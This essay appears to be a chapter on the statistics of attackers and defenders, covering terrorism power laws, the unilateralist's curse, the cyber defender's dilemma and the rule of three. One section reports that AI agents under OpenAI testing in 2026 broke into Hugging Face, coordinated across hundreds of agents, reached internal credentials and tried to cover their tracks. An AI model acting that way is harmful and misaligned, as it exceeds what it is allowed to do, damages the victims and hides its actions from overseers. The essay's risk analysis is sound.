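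That advice depends on large attacks being a rare outcome of the same process that produces small ones. The mathematician George Mohler doubted this in his comment on the paper, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (Mohler, 2013). The 2001 attack took an unusual amount of planning and coordination, and he questioned whether knives or firearms could ever kill tens of thousands of people in one attack. If they can't, a curve that includes knife attacks shouldn't extend to death tolls that high, and reducing the number of stabbings would do little to prevent the next large plot.

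Mohler also found that the power law fits the deadliest bombings badly. Clauset and Woodard had put the chance of a bombing as deadly as the 2001 attack at 37 percent over the forty years. When Mohler fitted a separate curve to the 43 worst bombings, the figure fell to about 4 percent. He admitted that 43 may be too few to fit a curve reliably. That is a fair worry, but it also applies to the original estimate, because moderate attacks largely determine the slope of its curve. He added that attacks cluster over weeks and months, so they aren't independent.

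The uncertainty may be greater than the published ranges suggest. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. In two of their six tests, ranges that should have contained that answer 90 percent of the time did so only 64 and 71 percent of the time. When Clauset and Woodard switched to a second database with a broader definition of terrorism, their estimate rose to 53 percent. The data show that a huge attack wasn't wildly improbable, but they are too sparse to settle whether the chance was nearer one in ten or one in two.

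The further people extend such a curve, the less they can trust it. For attacks in which the attacker and target came from different countries, the power law declines so slowly that it implies an infinite average number of deaths per attack. The number of people is finite, so the real curve must bend downwards somewhere, but we don't know where.

The essay *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* uses estimates of deaths in conflicts from 1400 to 2000. The worst 22 percent of years, in which conflict killed at least one person in a thousand worldwide, account for 76 percent of the damage. Above that death rate, deadlier years quickly become rarer, so the estimated risk of extinction depends heavily on which years are used. A power law fitted to the worst half of the years implies roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that conflict wipes out humanity. Fitted to only the 32 worst years, it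 implies a chance of about 1 in 100 billion.

The essay argues for the second figure because the most extreme years are the most informative about extinction. This is a good reason to distrust the first figure, but it doesn't make the second one reliable. Even in the worst year, conflict killed only about 1 percent of humanity, so both estimates extend a curve a hundredfold beyond the data. The worst years on the adjusted figures also came in the first half of the seventeenth century, largely because of the Thirty Years' War, so they aren't 32 separate observations. The essay's reply is that weapons kept improving over those six centuries and the curve still bent. But for most of that time nobody had a weapon that could kill a large share of humanity, so a curve drawn from those years can't show what such weapons would do.

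### Losses that nobody can undo

The size of a loss matters, but so does whether people can recover from it, as they do from some very large losses. Suppose a town has a 1 percent chance of burning down each year and takes ten years to rebuild. In the long run, it will be standing about 91 percent of the time. If nobody can rebuild it, its chance of still standing is about 37 percent after a century and less than 1 percent after five centuries.

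When the town can recover, a good decade makes up for a bad one, and it makes sense to judge the fire brigade by its average record. The order of events matters if the town can't recover. A brigade that fails in its third year but would have put out every fire for the next 200 has a good average, but the town is destroyed before those later successes can protect it.

Bostrom writes that President Kennedy reportedly once put the chance of a nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and one in two. If three separate crises each carried that risk, the chance of avoiding war in all three would be between 13 and 30 percent. Better diplomacy after the first war could prevent a second, but it could not bring back the people killed in the first.

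Even so, the defender's position doesn't have to be as hopeless as "lucky always" suggests. If the annual risk never falls, the loss is certain eventually. But suppose the town starts with the same 1 percent risk and halves it every ten years. Its chance of never burning down is then about 82 percent. More than half of the total risk comes in the first ten years, so a precaution that arrives a decade late can't prevent most of it.

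### When the most optimistic person decides

Publishing a secret is also irreversible, and the people who do it may mean well. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several people can act alone, the person with the most favourable view of the action decides for everyone.

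Suppose five countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. All five want what is best for the world, and releasing the particles would in fact do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale. None of them knows this. Each makes its own estimate, which is the true value plus a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. The five estimates might be

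−2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.3 and +0.2

Their average is −0.9, which is nearly right. But the fifth country thinks the project is worthwhile and goes ahead, so the good judgment of the other four makes no difference. The first country's estimate is nearly as far from the truth as the fifth's, but its mistake is harmless because it only makes that country more determined to do nothing.

A single country has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the project to be good. The formula for repeated attempts gives the chance that at least one of the five does so:

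1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 58 percent

If five countries each decide for themselves, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 percent. With twenty countries it is 97 percent. If the five voted and respected the result, the chance of a majority in favour would be about 3 percent. If they averaged their estimates, the chance of a positive average would be about 1 percent. The five countries are equally fallible in each case, so the difference comes entirely from how they decide. Even letting the country with the tallest leader decide for everyone, a rule adapted from a joke in the paper, would cut the risk from 58 percent to 16 percent.

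These figures hold only if the countries make independent mistakes. If all five relied on the same faulty climate model, they would be wrong together, and the risk would stay at 16 percent whether there were five countries or fifty. But voting would no longer help, because the majority would share the error. In practice, experts often read the same papers and use the same data, so both the curse and the benefit of a vote are probably weaker than in the simple model.

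A country can also protect itself without consulting the others. It can reason that its decision matters only if every other country has decided against the project, which is evidence that the project is bad. It should therefore act only if its own estimate is well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if good and bad projects are equally common and vary in size about as much as the errors in the estimates, four countries should each act only if their estimate is at least 1. For a project with a true value of −1, this cuts the chance that somebody acts from about 50 percent to 9 percent. The rule would rarely block a project with a true value of +1, because at least one of the four would still go ahead 94 percent of the time.

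*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* criticises people who treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in any group whose members can act alone. The paper is right that sufficiently rational agents can largely avoid the problem, but they have to know that they are in this situation and roughly how many others are too. A scientist who has just made a secret discovery may not know either of these things.

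Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite bias, toward blocking good projects. If each of the five countries can veto a project with a true value of +1, the most pessimistic country decides, and the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is again 58 percent. Bostrom and colleagues mention the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, though national interest explains some of those vetoes.

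One of their clearest examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released them there, and in 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, did. He reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The case shows how one release can outweigh everyone else's restraint, though it doesn't fit the model perfectly, because Austin wanted something to hunt and wasn't acting purely for the common good.

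Bostrom and colleagues raise the main objection to their paper themselves, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession as a reason to reject the paper's advice. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that a bias towards it did some good.

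Their own model supports a better argument for the critics. If the project's true value is +1, a single country would wrongly reject it 16 percent of the time, but at least one of five will almost certainly carry it out. Letting anyone act therefore helps a lot when most projects are good, or when the bad ones are easy to reverse. It becomes dangerous when a mistake could be very large or permanent, so a rule that suits whistleblowers may be terrible for releasing organisms that breed.

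### Inventors need only one success too

The first telegraph cables across the Atlantic show what people gain when they can keep trying. Before 1858, the fastest message between New York and London went by ship and took more than a week. The American businessman Cyrus Field led five efforts to lay a cable. He put in much of his own money and kept raising more after others had lost interest. Grace thinks his persistence may have made fast communication across the ocean possible years earlier.

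Most of the efforts to lay a transatlantic cable failed, but in 1858 one cable carried messages. It was terrible by later standards. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took more than 16 hours to send, and Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. But for a message of 140 characters, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* finds a jump of 2,085 years. The earlier failures did not reduce this jump, because a speed record depends only on the fastest system that works.

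In this kind of work, one success can pay for many failures if it earns enough. Suppose each attempt costs £1 million and has a one in five chance of earning £10 million. Most attempts would fail, but the average return would be £2 million, twice the cost, so a backer who looked only at the failure rate would turn down a good investment. Five independent attempts would have a 67 percent chance of producing at least one success.

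The cable also shows that a first success may not be enough. It stopped working after about six weeks, and the next working cable came eight years later. Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support. The attempts were correlated because they depended on Field and on investors who could all lose confidence at once. In the last year of the delay, a ship had laid more than a thousand miles of cable when the cable broke and its end sank. Field had to form a new company before he could try again.

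In 1866 Field succeeded with an improved cable. People then had a working cable to copy, and better ones followed over the next decades. An attacker who needs only one success can persist for the same reason Field did. But when a cable broke, the people who had chosen to take the risk bore most of the loss.

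## Does the attacker always have the advantage?

People who work in computer security call their version of the IRA's taunt the defender's dilemma. A defender has to stop every attempt to break in, because an intruder needs only one to succeed. Computer networks are a good place to test this claim because intruders attack them constantly and investigators can often reconstruct what happened.

### Any one route, but every step

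A large organisation's network usually has many ways in, such as a stolen password, a flaw in a program or an employee who opens the wrong attachment. An intruder needs only one of them to get in, but getting in is rarely enough. The intruder may also have to find the valuable data, gain permission to read it and copy it out, and the route is useless if any of these steps fails.

Suppose there are r routes, each with k steps, and every step has probability p of success. If everything is independent, the rule for chains and the formula for repeated attempts combine to give

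chance that at least one route works = 1 − (1 − pᵏ)ʳ

Suppose an intruder has 50 possible routes and a 50 percent chance of completing each step. If each route has only one step, the intruder is practically certain to succeed on at least one. With five steps per route, the chance falls to 80 percent, and with ten, to 5 percent. Whether the attacker has the advantage therefore depends on the number of steps in each route as well as the number of routes.

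*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. The first list includes the argument that attackers need only one success, and the second includes the argument that they must get through all the defences. Both are true because, as Lohn explains, an attacker has to get past every defence in a campaign, but only one campaign has to succeed.

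Some attack routes do have only one step. A flaw called Heartbleed let attackers read other people's private information directly from websites, because the servers that users were meant to connect to also held everyone else's data. Several steps can also offer little more protection than one if they share a weakness, as when the same key opens ten locked doors.

### The intruder's dilemma

Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, reverses the saying. Once intruders are inside, they have to avoid leaving any sign that the defender notices, because the defender needs to notice only one to start responding.

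Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps and the defender has a 10 percent chance of noticing each one. The chance that the whole intrusion goes unnoticed is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent

A defender who misses nine steps out of ten therefore still catches about two-thirds of intrusions. Longer intrusions are riskier for the intruder. With the same chance of noticing each step, a defender would miss only about 3 percent of completed 32-step attacks like the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. Bejtlich similarly argues that someone is more likely to spot an intrusion as it spreads to more machines.

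But a defender who notices an intruder still needs time to stop them. Suppose responding takes as long as three of the intruder's steps. Only alarms during the first seven steps then come early enough, and the intruder's chance of finishing rises from 35 percent to 48 percent. If the intruder works twice as fast, only alarms during the first four steps help, and the chance rises to 66 percent. This is one reason Lohn thinks it matters whether AI speeds up attackers or defenders more. Defenders can also slow intruders down, for example by holding large file transfers until a person approves them, but this slows ordinary work too.

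The calculation also assumes that somebody is watching. Suppose half of all organisations have no chance of noticing any step and the other half have a 20 percent chance at each. The average chance per step is still 10 percent, but about 55 percent of intrusions would go unnoticed. If intruders could tell which organisations weren't watching and attacked only those, nobody would notice any of the intrusions. Bejtlich concedes that detection depends on how much of the network the security team can see, and that the team often has no control over this because it doesn't own the computers.

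### What a failure costs the attacker

Whether the defender's dilemma or the intruder's matters more depends largely on what happens to an attacker who fails. If detection ends the campaign, the attacker in the ten-step example has only one try, with a 35 percent chance of going unnoticed. An attacker who can start again after each detection is almost certain to achieve at least one unnoticed intrusion in 20 independent tries.

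| Chance of noticing each of ten steps | Chance that one try goes unnoticed | Chance that at least one of 20 tries goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 11% | 90% |
| 30% | 3% | 44% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 2% |

Being able to retry without penalty helps an attacker a lot against a mediocre defender but much less against a good one, unless the attacker can keep trying almost indefinitely.

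Most real attackers are somewhere in between, because a failure sometimes ends the campaign and sometimes doesn't. Let s be the chance that a try succeeds and q the chance that a failure puts the attacker out of action for good. The chance of eventual success is then

s / (s + q(1 − s))

If each attempt has a 35 percent chance of success, the attacker eventually succeeds 84 percent of the time when one failure in ten stops them from trying again, and 52 percent of the time when half of failures do. Arresting more of the people who get caught can therefore protect a network even if its alarms don't improve.

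Defenders can also learn from failed attacks. Lohn notes that a failed attack does the attacker little harm unless it reveals methods or equipment that the attacker wanted to use again. If the defender's chance of noticing each step starts at 10 percent and rises by 10 percentage points after every failed try, even an attacker who never gives up would succeed only about 44 percent of the time. Defenders also share what they learn, often automatically through antivirus updates, so an attacker who fails against one company may no longer be able to use the same method against thousands of others.

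Some attackers lose much more than others when an attack fails. A criminal who sends a million fraudulent emails loses almost nothing when a spam filter stops one, but a government that has spent years preparing to sabotage a power grid may lose both its access and its method if someone notices. The saying therefore probably applies better to mass crime, where each success usually does limited damage, than to the rare operations that could do the most harm.

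The attacker's aim matters too. Lohn points out that if an attack has to succeed during a crisis, the defender may only need to delay it until the crisis is over. One success may not be enough for a spy who wants to stay inside a network, since they might have to break in again each time they're discovered.

### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when attackers and defenders both double their efforts, one side often gains an advantage. In their models, growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

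One of the models concerns software flaws that attackers can exploit because the defender doesn't know about them. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and fixes D. If the two search independently, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is

A × (N − D) / N

where neither A nor D can be greater than N. Take a system with 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the defender will on average have found only one of the attacker's ten, which leaves nine for the attacker to use. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker is back to nine, and if each finds all 100, there are none left.

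An attacker who needs only one flaw may not care whether they have 25 usable flaws or nine. Even if each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, there is a 99 percent chance that the attacker has found the one the defender missed. Although this seems to strongly support the defender's dilemma, the attacker's work increases long before the defender finds every flaw. To expect one usable flaw, the attacker has to find two if the defender has fixed half of them, ten if the defender has fixed 90 percent, and all 100 if the defender has fixed 99 percent. At some point, most attackers will give up and do something else.

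Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a land invasion. Suppose a border has ten places where an army could attack, each with room for 10,000 soldiers, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every one the defender loses. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its soldiers evenly across the ten places.

- With 5,000 soldiers on each side, the attacker sends everyone to one place, meets 500 defenders and gets 4,000 soldiers through.
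- With 20,000 on each side, the attacker fills two places, meets 2,000 defenders at each and gets 12,000 through.
- With 50,000 on each side, there are 5,000 defenders at every place. They can destroy the 10,000 attackers who fit there, so nobody gets through.

A small army leaves gaps that a concentrated attack can exploit, while a large one covers the whole border. France's Maginot Line, the fortifications along part of its eastern border, didn't extend along the border with Belgium, and Germany took advantage of this when it invaded in 1940. Cost seems to have been a significant reason for the gap, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have defended itself better if both countries had had twice the resources. They think greater resources on both sides may also help defenders against swarms of drones, but probably not against missiles.

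Better tools for finding software flaws have much the same effect as more effort. If AI provides such tools to everyone, the model implies that attackers may gain first and defenders later. The model doesn't predict when that shift would happen, and this result depends heavily on two of its assumptions.

One is that the flaws the two sides find overlap only by chance. If both use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender. Lohn imagines a strong defending AI that fixes a million flaws and a weaker attacking AI that finds only a thousand. If both search at random and the defender has fixed 99 percent of all flaws, the attacker is almost certain to have found at least one that still works. If the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker has none. Measuring how much the findings of real tools overlap would therefore be more useful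 than counting the flaws each side finds.

The other assumption is that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In practice, programmers change software all the time, and even a repair can introduce a flaw. Lohn thinks AI could speed up software development, which would give attackers more targets. Defenders can reach the favourable end of the model only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

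### Organisations that are slow to update

Finding a flaw helps the defender only if somebody then fixes it. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that much of the debate about AI and cyber conflict fits companies such as Google, which can pay for good security, but not what they call "trailing-edge organizations". These rely on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install updates. They cite British government figures showing that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

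Both dilemmas went against the defender at Equifax, an American company that keeps records of people's credit. In March 2017, the developers of a program it used announced a serious flaw. Equifax began updating its systems immediately and finished within days, but missed one old web application. Internal auditors had told the company years earlier that it needed an accurate list of its own systems. Intruders got in through the application on 13 May, and Equifax's monitoring was so poor that it didn't notice them until 30 July. They took records on about 148 million Americans.

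Most badly defended organisations have escaped this kind of disaster. Murphy and Stone think the main reason is that attacks have needed skilled people, and there are far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them. An attacker also has little reason to spend weeks on a company that will bring in almost nothing.

AI could change that calculation suddenly. Suppose an attacker would earn $20,000 by breaking into a small company, and one attempt in twenty succeeds, so each attempt is worth $1,000 on average. If an attempt costs $2,000 in skilled labour, it isn't worth making. If AI makes attempts 20 percent cheaper every year, an attempt will still cost slightly more than $1,000 after three years but only about $820 after four. Attacking every similar company then becomes profitable, so the number of attacks may jump even though the cost has fallen steadily.

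Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make failed attacks less risky for attackers. Police and intelligence agencies often identify attackers by their habits and the tools they have used, and AI could remove some of these clues. If so, fewer attackers will fear arrest, and more will be able to try again. Lohn is less sure, because AI may also help investigators make sense of scattered evidence, and attackers will still have motives and equipment that can give them away. Neither paper measures the effect, which may well matter more than how many flaws AI can find.

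Lohn concludes that AI will help attackers in some ways and defenders in others. One lasting advantage for defenders is that they control the network, so they can run the most powerful AI they can afford on their own machines. An intruder has to use the victim's computers or send data in and out, and either can set off an alarm.

### Why the predicted catastrophes have not happened

Intruders get into computer networks all the time, yet the worst predictions haven't come true. Ciaran Martin, who used to head Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recalls in *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* that the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, was one of many leaders in the early 2010s who warned of something like a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Martin wrote in June 2025 that no such catastrophe had occurred. Two attacks in 2017, one by North Korea and one by Russia, did more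 than $10 billion of damage within six weeks, but official statistics in most developed countries tend not to attribute any deaths to cyberattacks.

Martin gives three reasons. First, people usually don't leave human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in August 2023, airlines cancelled many flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely. Hospitals are the main exception, because a network failure can delay urgent operations. Second, the most damaging attacks have required years of work by skilled teams, so only a few governments could carry them out, and those governments think hard about retaliation. Third, defenders can use the same tools as attackers, for example to scan for known weaknesses and fix them.

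None of these reasons requires defenders to keep every intruder out. The record is therefore good evidence that one successful intrusion doesn't usually lead to catastrophe, but not that intrusions are rare. It is also weak evidence about the most capable attackers. American officials believe that China could launch devastating attacks on American infrastructure but is unlikely to do so outside a serious confrontation. If they are right, the defences against such attacks have not yet been properly tested.

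Martin worries most that the number of capable attackers may not stay small, because AI makes attacks cheaper and easier, and a terrorist group may not fear retaliation the way a government does. Whether human safety depends on computer security is more a matter of choice. For example, a railway that stops its trains when the signals fail will still be safe if hackers get better.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

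In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human supervision. About 1,200 agents were involved in the wider incident, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* reports that about 700 of them took part in the break-in, and OpenAI confirmed that figure.

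The 700 agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together, so their effort was closer to one very large attempt than to 700 separate ones. It would therefore be a mistake to put 700 into the formula for repeated attempts. Agents that share what they learn don't have to repeat each other's mistakes, which makes a group more dangerous than the same number working alone. But if they all depend on the same way in, a defender can stop them all by closing it.

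The operation was also large enough to leave many traces. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events and says the company's AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm. This fits Bejtlich's view that big intrusions are easier to spot. But the agents had been active inside the company's systems over a weekend and had reached some internal data and credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models or data on its site.

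OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents too, since it was running the tests. It later admitted that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Many of the agents tried to cover their tracks. If an intruder cuts the chance of detection at each step from 10 percent to 5 percent, the share of ten-step intrusions that go unnoticed rises from 35 percent to 60 percent.

The incident proves that hundreds of agents can cooperate in a real intrusion. Nobody has compared it with the same attempt by seven agents or by 70, so we don't know whether it required hundreds or how much the extra agents helped. A single case also can't give a success rate. And because the agents belonged to one of the world's leading AI companies, the incident is weaker evidence about what a criminal group with less computing power could do.

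When Hugging Face investigated, its staff first asked commercial AI models to help analyse the records, but the models' safety rules blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. The staff then switched to a freely available model on the company's own computers and did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it.

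## What does a record of failed attempts prove?

The absence of a disaster so far is some evidence against a future one, but how much depends on how many attempts have failed and whether the next ones will resemble them. Nobody has yet carried out the "cyber Pearl Harbor" that American officials feared, and many people conclude that nobody will. Geer (2015), a computer security researcher, imagines a member of the public telling him that "if it was all that likely it would have happened by now". People say much the same about engineered plagues and accidental nuclear war.

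### The rule of three

Suppose 300 attempts have all failed. If each had a 1 percent chance of success and they were independent, the chance of that record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

A success rate above 1 percent would make such a record even less likely. Statisticians therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. For more than about 30 attempts, a simple rule gives nearly the same answer:

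upper limit on the success rate ≈ 3 / n

The three is the average number of successes at that rate, and an average of three still leaves about a 5 percent chance of none. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed no deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, another 1,000 attempts would produce ten successes on average, and the chance of no successes would be about 1 in 23,000. So a record of 300 failures doesn't rule out a catastrophe.

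The same record fits a rate of zero best, because that is the only rate at which 300 failures were certain. The rule of three gives the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, and that rate is usually well above the most likely one. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators tell drug companies to use the rule for side effects that no patient had in trials, and that the rule can make such side effects look more common than they are.

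In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5n) as a less pessimistic estimate. For 300 failures this is about 0.13 percent, which would still give the next 1,000 attempts about a 74 percent chance of including a success. But people can't distinguish an impossible task from a difficult one with a formula that uses only the number of failures. They need other knowledge of the task, and what they believed beforehand makes a big difference.

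| Belief before the attempts | Chance of a success in the next 1,000 attempts, after 300 failures |
|---|---|
| Every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely | 77% |
| Even odds that success is impossible or has a 1 in 1,000 chance each time | 27% |
| Even odds that success is impossible or has a 1 in 10 chance each time | Almost 0% |

The 300 failures practically rule out a success rate of 1 in 10, but a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce the same record 74 percent of the time. An unbroken record of failures is therefore good evidence against high success rates but not against low ones.

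Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that people should use what they already know. The first belief in the table, for example, implies a 50 percent chance that most attempts succeed, which is absurd for most rare harms. Their main example is a new dye for medical scans. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could be as high as 1.8 percent, twelve times the old dye's. Winkler and colleagues start by assuming that the new dye is probably about as safe as the old one, and get a best estimate of 0.022 percent.

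That estimate seems too optimistic for so few patients. If the new dye were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78 percent chance that none of the 167 patients would have a reaction. The estimate is so low mainly because the starting assumption gave a lot of weight to rates very close to zero. Prior knowledge helps, but the estimate depends on how accurate that knowledge is.

Assuming the worst isn't always cautious either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the test's rate of false alarms were as high as the rule of three allows, the chance that she had the disorder would be 1.8 percent, compared with 5.3 percent under the paper's best estimate of that rate. Assuming the worst about the test would therefore have made her parents and doctors less worried about her.

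### Counting the attempts

All of these formulas require the number of attempts. If a city has gone 3,000 days without a terrorist attack but only three groups tried, its record consists of three failures, which are consistent with a success rate as high as 63 percent. But the police may have stopped dozens of plots so early that nobody counted them, in which case the record is better than it looks.

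Eric Jardine argued that people should compare the amount of cybercrime with the size of the internet. Geer agrees in principle, but replies that nobody can count all the things that could have gone wrong. Without that number, nobody can show that the rate is low or high.

The record may also leave out successes. When a study reports that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Spies can also steal secrets without anyone noticing, and the record then shows no theft. Records of large disasters are more likely to be complete, because an epidemic or a collapsed bridge is hard to miss.

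When attempts are correlated, a long run of failures can be evidence that a safeguard is weak. Suppose the owner of a lock is 99 percent sure that it is good, meaning that each burglar has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening it. Otherwise the lock is bad, and anyone with the right tool could open it, but no burglar so far has had that tool. After 1,000 failed burglaries, the owner should be about 97 percent sure that the lock is good. After 5,000 failures this falls to 40 percent, and after 10,000 to less than 1 percent. Someone should have opened a good lock by then, so the long run of failures suggests that the lock is bad and the burglars all lacked the right tool.

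*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds the same effect in software. When the tests may not be independent, the most cautious estimate of confidence in a program rises with the first failure-free tests, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. But *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which uses a nuclear reactor's safety system as an example, finds that confidence keeps rising if the system may have no faults. The same is roughly true of the lock. If the owner had first thought there was a 10 percent chance that nobody could ever open it, a very long record of failed attempts would raise the odds of that to about ten to one in favour.

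### When conditions change

The rule of three also assumes that future attempts will be like past ones, and rising capability makes that doubtful. If 300 groups failed because they lacked a skill, and a new tool supplies it, their failures are weak evidence that the 301st group will fail too.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns about what the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the tendency to believe that nothing can be worse than what has already happened. It proposes that teams write detailed stories about disasters that have never occurred, and that insurers then estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. The American government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. Such stories can reveal dangers missing from the record, but they can't show how often those dangers will occur.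 A detailed story can also make an unlikely event seem more likely than it is, though Carpenter and colleagues think careful estimates would restrain such fears.

The rates of natural events can also change. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes a study published after the 2011 tsunami that caused the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant. Records going back to the year 840 showed that earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more had become more frequent in the area, so the estimated risk depended on whether the analyst assumed a constant rate or a rising one. Early records may have missed some earthquakes, which would make the rate appear to rise even if it hadn't.

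Old evidence can still be useful after conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven safely in one environment and then moves to another. They combine its record in the new environment with part of its record in the old one. In a simple version of this idea, each old attempt counts as a fraction w of a new one:

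effective number of attempts = new attempts + w × old attempts

Suppose 1,000 attempts failed before a new tool appeared, and 50 have failed since. If the old attempts count fully, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the chance that an attempt succeeds. If each old attempt counts as a tenth of a new one, the limit is 2 percent, and if the old attempts don't count at all, it is 6 percent. The result depends mostly on w, the weight given to each old attempt. We can't estimate w from the old record, so somebody has to judge how much difference the tool has made.

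It is often better to analyze different situations separately, as *CUBICS* (2026) does when estimating failure rates for systems that use machine learning. If only ten of 300 failed attempts used the new tool, the limit is 26 percent for attempts with the tool, but 1 percent for all 300 together.

It also helps to know why each attempt failed. If the police caught the attackers because a neighbour reported them, the failure is still relevant, since a better laboratory tool would not have saved them, but it is no longer relevant if they failed because they didn't know how to make the weapon and the tool now provides that knowledge. Engineers similarly reuse old evidence for individual parts of a new system. According to Paté-Cornell, the designers of the first nuclear power stations got their best data from reactors on US Navy submarines, because many of the parts were similar.

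### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is one of the best-known cases of a group that tried to cause a catastrophe and mostly failed. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Aum had to bring about the apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. The cult wanted to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*. After failing to win seats in parliament, it turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device to cause earthquakes.

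In the early 1990s Aum tried several times to attack people with biological weapons in and around Tokyo, apparently without killing anyone. In 1994 it killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto with sarin, a nerve agent. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands.

One reading is that persistent attackers eventually succeed. Aum failed with biological weapons, then switched to another kind and killed people with it. Someone who knew only about the biological attacks in 1993 might have wrongly concluded that the cult was harmless.

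The other reading is that even a rich group fell far short of its aims. Aum had a lot of money, members with scientific training and several years to work. Few terrorist groups have had as much. Aum wanted a world war, but its worst attack killed thirteen people.

Both readings are correct because they define success differently. Aum succeeded if success means killing people with an unconventional weapon, but failed every time if it means ending civilisation. It made only a few attempts, and the same people planned them all and probably repeated some of their mistakes, so statistically they were closer to one attempt than to several. That is far too few to show that no other group could do better.

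Kallenborn and Ackerman add that failed attempts may be a biased guide, since a successful one might look different. This is a fair warning, but the failures still show which difficulties a rich and determined group could not overcome at the time. If Aum's biological programme failed mainly because its members lacked knowledge, the case will become less reassuring as that knowledge becomes easier to get. It will remain relevant for longer if the main cause was carelessness or bad organisation.

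### Near misses

Near misses fall between harmless failures and disasters, and they can show how close a system came to failing. Paté-Cornell gives the example of BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which followed several near misses that people ignored. The well was difficult, and by her account the crew hoped that because it had not yet failed catastrophically, it would not do so on their watch.

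A near miss can also be evidence that a safeguard works, and the crew of a rig may well see it that way. Suppose two chemical plants each have three safety devices in series, and each plant has had 100 faults without an accident. At the first plant, the first device stopped all 100. At the second, ten faults got past the first device, three of those got past the second, and the third device stopped all three.

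The rule of three gives both plants the same limit, an accident in at most 3 percent of faults. But the first plant has never needed its second or third device, while the second plant has been one device away from an accident three times. Those near misses are strong evidence that the second plant's first two devices are poor. Its third device worked each time, but this is only weak evidence that it is good, because three successes are consistent with a device that fails 63 percent of the time.

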